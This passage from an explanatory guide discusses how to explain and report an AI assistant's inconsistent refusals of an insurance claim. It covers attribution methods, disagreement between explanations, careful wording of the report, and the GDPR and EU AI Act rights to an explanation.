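A second method can expose a mistake that the first would make every time, but the two may also disagree because they measure different things. Sengupta and colleagues scored the parts of one prompt twice, once by removing them one at a time and once with their own method, RISE. Removal gave the question at the end of the prompt a score of 0.92, whereas RISE gave it roughly zero and divided the credit between the instructions and the background passages.

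The 0.92 is a reasonable result because a model has nothing to answer without a question, though they regard it as a failure of the removal method. RISE scores only what is unique to each part, so reporting either score without saying what it measures would mislead the reader.

Stability also depends on how it is measured. When Sengupta and colleagues added repetition and paraphrases to prompts, the correlation between the rankings before and after was only 0.31 for RISE, which had been reported as stable, compared with 0.81 for the removal method. They interpret the low correlation as RISE correctly moving credit away from repeated text, but a user would still often get a different ranking after an edit that left the answer unchanged.

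A good second method for the insurer is to reverse the experiment. The clerk deleted the sentence about the stain from Monday's file, and could now add it to a neighbour's file that the assistant almost always pays. If refusals of the neighbour's file rise from 2 in 40 to 21 in 40 (also invented numbers), the sentence matters beyond Monday's file. If they don't rise, its effect probably depends on something else in Monday's file, such as the exclusion for slow leaks.

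### When several explanations fit

Pan Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, uses a made-up credit score to show how accurate models can lead to different explanations. The score follows an exact formula:

$$\text{score} = 850 + 2.5H - 15I - 4D - 100U$$

$H$ is the length of a person's credit history, $I$ the number of credit inquiries, $D$ the number of late payments and $U$ the share of available credit in use. Li generated 10,000 scores, trained five kinds of model to predict them and explained the models with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

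In a simple formula like this, a factor's importance is its weight multiplied by how far people typically are from the average. Credit history is spread evenly from 0 to 50, so people are on average 12.5 away from the middle, and 2.5 × 12.5 is 31.25. The table compares the true values with those for three of the models:

| | History | Inquiries | Late payments | Credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
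| True values | 31.25 | 37.5 | 24 | 25 |
| Support vector machine | 27.7 | 35.6 | 22.9 | 22.7 |
| Convolutional network | 35.4 | 37.8 | 25.4 | 22.6 |
| Recurrent network | 31.4 | 41.8 | 22.1 | 23.7 |

All five models had low errors and ranked inquiries first and history second, but two reversed the order of the last two factors. An applicant might therefore hear that late payments mattered more than credit in use, or the opposite, depending on which model the lender happened to choose.

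These were different models, so each explanation may describe its own model correctly. The result is mainly another reason not to apply one model's explanation to another model or to the world. The insurer has a related problem with a single model, because the two explanations of the stain fit its results equally well. The insurer should keep both until a test distinguishes between them.

Li recommends building a set of equally good explanations and combining them, and reports that this improves predictions on three kinds of business and medical data. But Li counts an explanation as faithful if it reflects the true relationships in the data, whereas the manager wants to explain what the assistant does, including any mistaken relationship it has learned.

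Li also proves that an explanation simpler than the model can fail when the mix of cases changes. Suppose an explanation predicts almost as well as the model overall, to within $\varepsilon_0$, but is worse by at least $\delta$ on some group of cases. If a share $\lambda$ of the cases now comes from that group and the rest from the original mix, the explanation's extra error is at least

$$\lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0$$

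For example, the manager's explanation might mispredict the assistant's usual verdict for only 1% of current files, but for half of the few that include a plumber's report. If the insurer starts asking for these reports and 30% of its files then include one, the error rate will rise to at least 0.30 × 0.50 − 0.01, or 14%. The report should therefore state which files the explanation covers.

### Predicting new cases

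The clerk can test the two explanations of the stain on the new wordings. Suppose the assistant refuses 27 times in 40 when the note describes brown rings that took months to form, and 3 times in 40 when it mentions a stain from an old tin of paint. This result would strongly favour the explanation based on the age of the leak. It would make that explanation a better guide to future files, though it wouldn't prove that the model estimates an age internally.

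For a broader check, the manager can take the earlier prediction test herself by estimating the refusal rates for ten new files. She can then compare her errors with those of a simple guess, such as the assistant's average refusal rate for every file. If her predictions are off by nine percentage points on average and the simple guess is off by 24, the explanation is useful. She can't expect perfection, because a rate measured over 40 runs typically differs from a true rate of 65% by about six points.

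### Writing the claim-file report

The report should separate what the insurer measured from what it inferred or couldn't test. With an invented model version and dates, it might read:

> The assistant refused this claim on Monday 16 November 2026 and paid it on a rerun. According to the logs, both runs used the same documents, instructions, settings and model version (4.2). Between 17 and 19 November, the clerk ran the same file another 40 times with version 4.2. The assistant refused the claim in 26 runs and paid it in 14, a refusal rate of 65% (95% interval: 49.5% to 77.9%). At that rate, two runs of the file disagree about 45% of the time. Removing the adjuster's note lowered the refusal rate by 35 percentage points (95% interval: 15 to 55). Deleting only the note's sentence about an old-looking stain lowered it by 60 points (44 to 76). Moving the note to the front of the file, which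 should not matter, lowered it by about 33 points (12 to 53). Changing the claimant's name made no detectable difference, but the clerk tried only one other name, and the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 19. The clerk found no explanation for the two original verdicts differing beyond the random draw of words. A small difference in the provider's servers, which the insurer can't inspect, may also have played a part. These results apply only to this file and this model version on these dates. They do not show how the model computes its verdict or whether the claim should be paid.

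The fifth paragraph answers the manager's original question, and she may find the answer disappointing. Someone trying to satisfy her could easily write the following sentences instead.

| Overclaimed version | Error |
|---|---|
| "The assistant refused the claim on Monday because of the stain." | The stain makes refusal more likely, but it was also in the file when the rerun paid. |
| "It was 65% sure that the claim was invalid." | 65% is how often the assistant refuses this file. It measures neither confidence nor the merits of the claim. |
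| "It confirmed the reason when we asked." | The model wrote that explanation after the verdict, and it gave other reasons in other runs. |
| "The note accounts for 35 of the 65 points, and the policy for the rest." | Effects don't add up like this. Deleting one sentence of the note had a larger effect than removing all of it. |
| "The claimant's name played no part." | The test was too small to rule out a large effect. |
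| "The rerun corrected the mistake." | Neither run shows which answer was right. |
| "The assistant refuses claims that involve old stains." | The clerk tested one file with one model version over three days, and the assistant still paid in 14 of 40 runs. |

These sentences are easy to write because most of them contain some truth. The report avoids their errors mainly by giving rates instead of a single reason and stating how large an effect the tests could have missed.

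### What the law gives the claimant

The claimant may also have a legal right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

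The Court held that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. A company also can't refuse to explain because the system is too complicated. If it objects that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

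The Court added that, for this kind of profiling, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Outsiders can produce one by editing the context and rerunning the model. The assistant's own explanation would be much riskier to rely on, because it may not describe the procedure the model "actually applied".

The ruling doesn't deal with systems that give different results for the same data, as the assistant did in the burst-pipe case. If the insurer told the claimant that it would have paid without the sentence about the stain, it would be wrong in some runs, because the assistant sometimes pays with the sentence and occasionally refuses without it. An accurate letter would say that the assistant refused her claim in 26 of 40 test runs with the sentence and in two of 40 without it. It should probably also say that the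 software chooses words partly at random, because that is part of the procedure. The ruling doesn't require any court to accept such a letter, but the letter would be more honest than one that gives a single definite reason.

The Court also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the favourable result it had reported and the one it had used. A claimant who learned about the rerun could argue by analogy that the insurer must explain why it got both "refuse" and "pay". The insurer could explain how sampling works, but it could not give a reason from her file for the difference. The GDPR also gives people the right to have a human step in and to contest the decision. When results are this divided, those rights would probably help the claimant more than a longer explanation.

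These GDPR rights cover decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An insurer can't necessarily avoid them by having someone else approve the result. As the law firm Arthur Cox notes, the Court ruled in an earlier case, *SCHUFA*, that an automated credit score counts as a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. According to Li, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Giving those reasons would be just as awkward for a lender whose model approved the same application on a second run.

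Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. The text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, covers people subject to a decision that an organisation bases on output from a "high-risk" AI system. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, the right covers decisions in which a human takes part, so it goes further than the GDPR in that respect.

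It isn't entirely clear when people can start using this right. The 2026 amendment postponed many of the Act's rules, but Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which sets out the amended timetable, doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions to the general start date of 2 August 2026, so on paper the right already applies. However, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the amendment postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, in most cases until 2 December 2027. Until then, a claimant may struggle to show that a system is legally high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes access to essential services, but that doesn't settle whether a household insurance claim is covered.

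If Article 86 does apply, reruns create a practical difficulty, because the right concerns a decision based on the system's output. A clerk who sees "refuse" and then "pay" before refusing the claim has either based the decision on two conflicting outputs or ignored one of them. The insurer should record every output the clerk saw, since an explanation that included only the "refuse" output would omit evidence in the claimant's favour.
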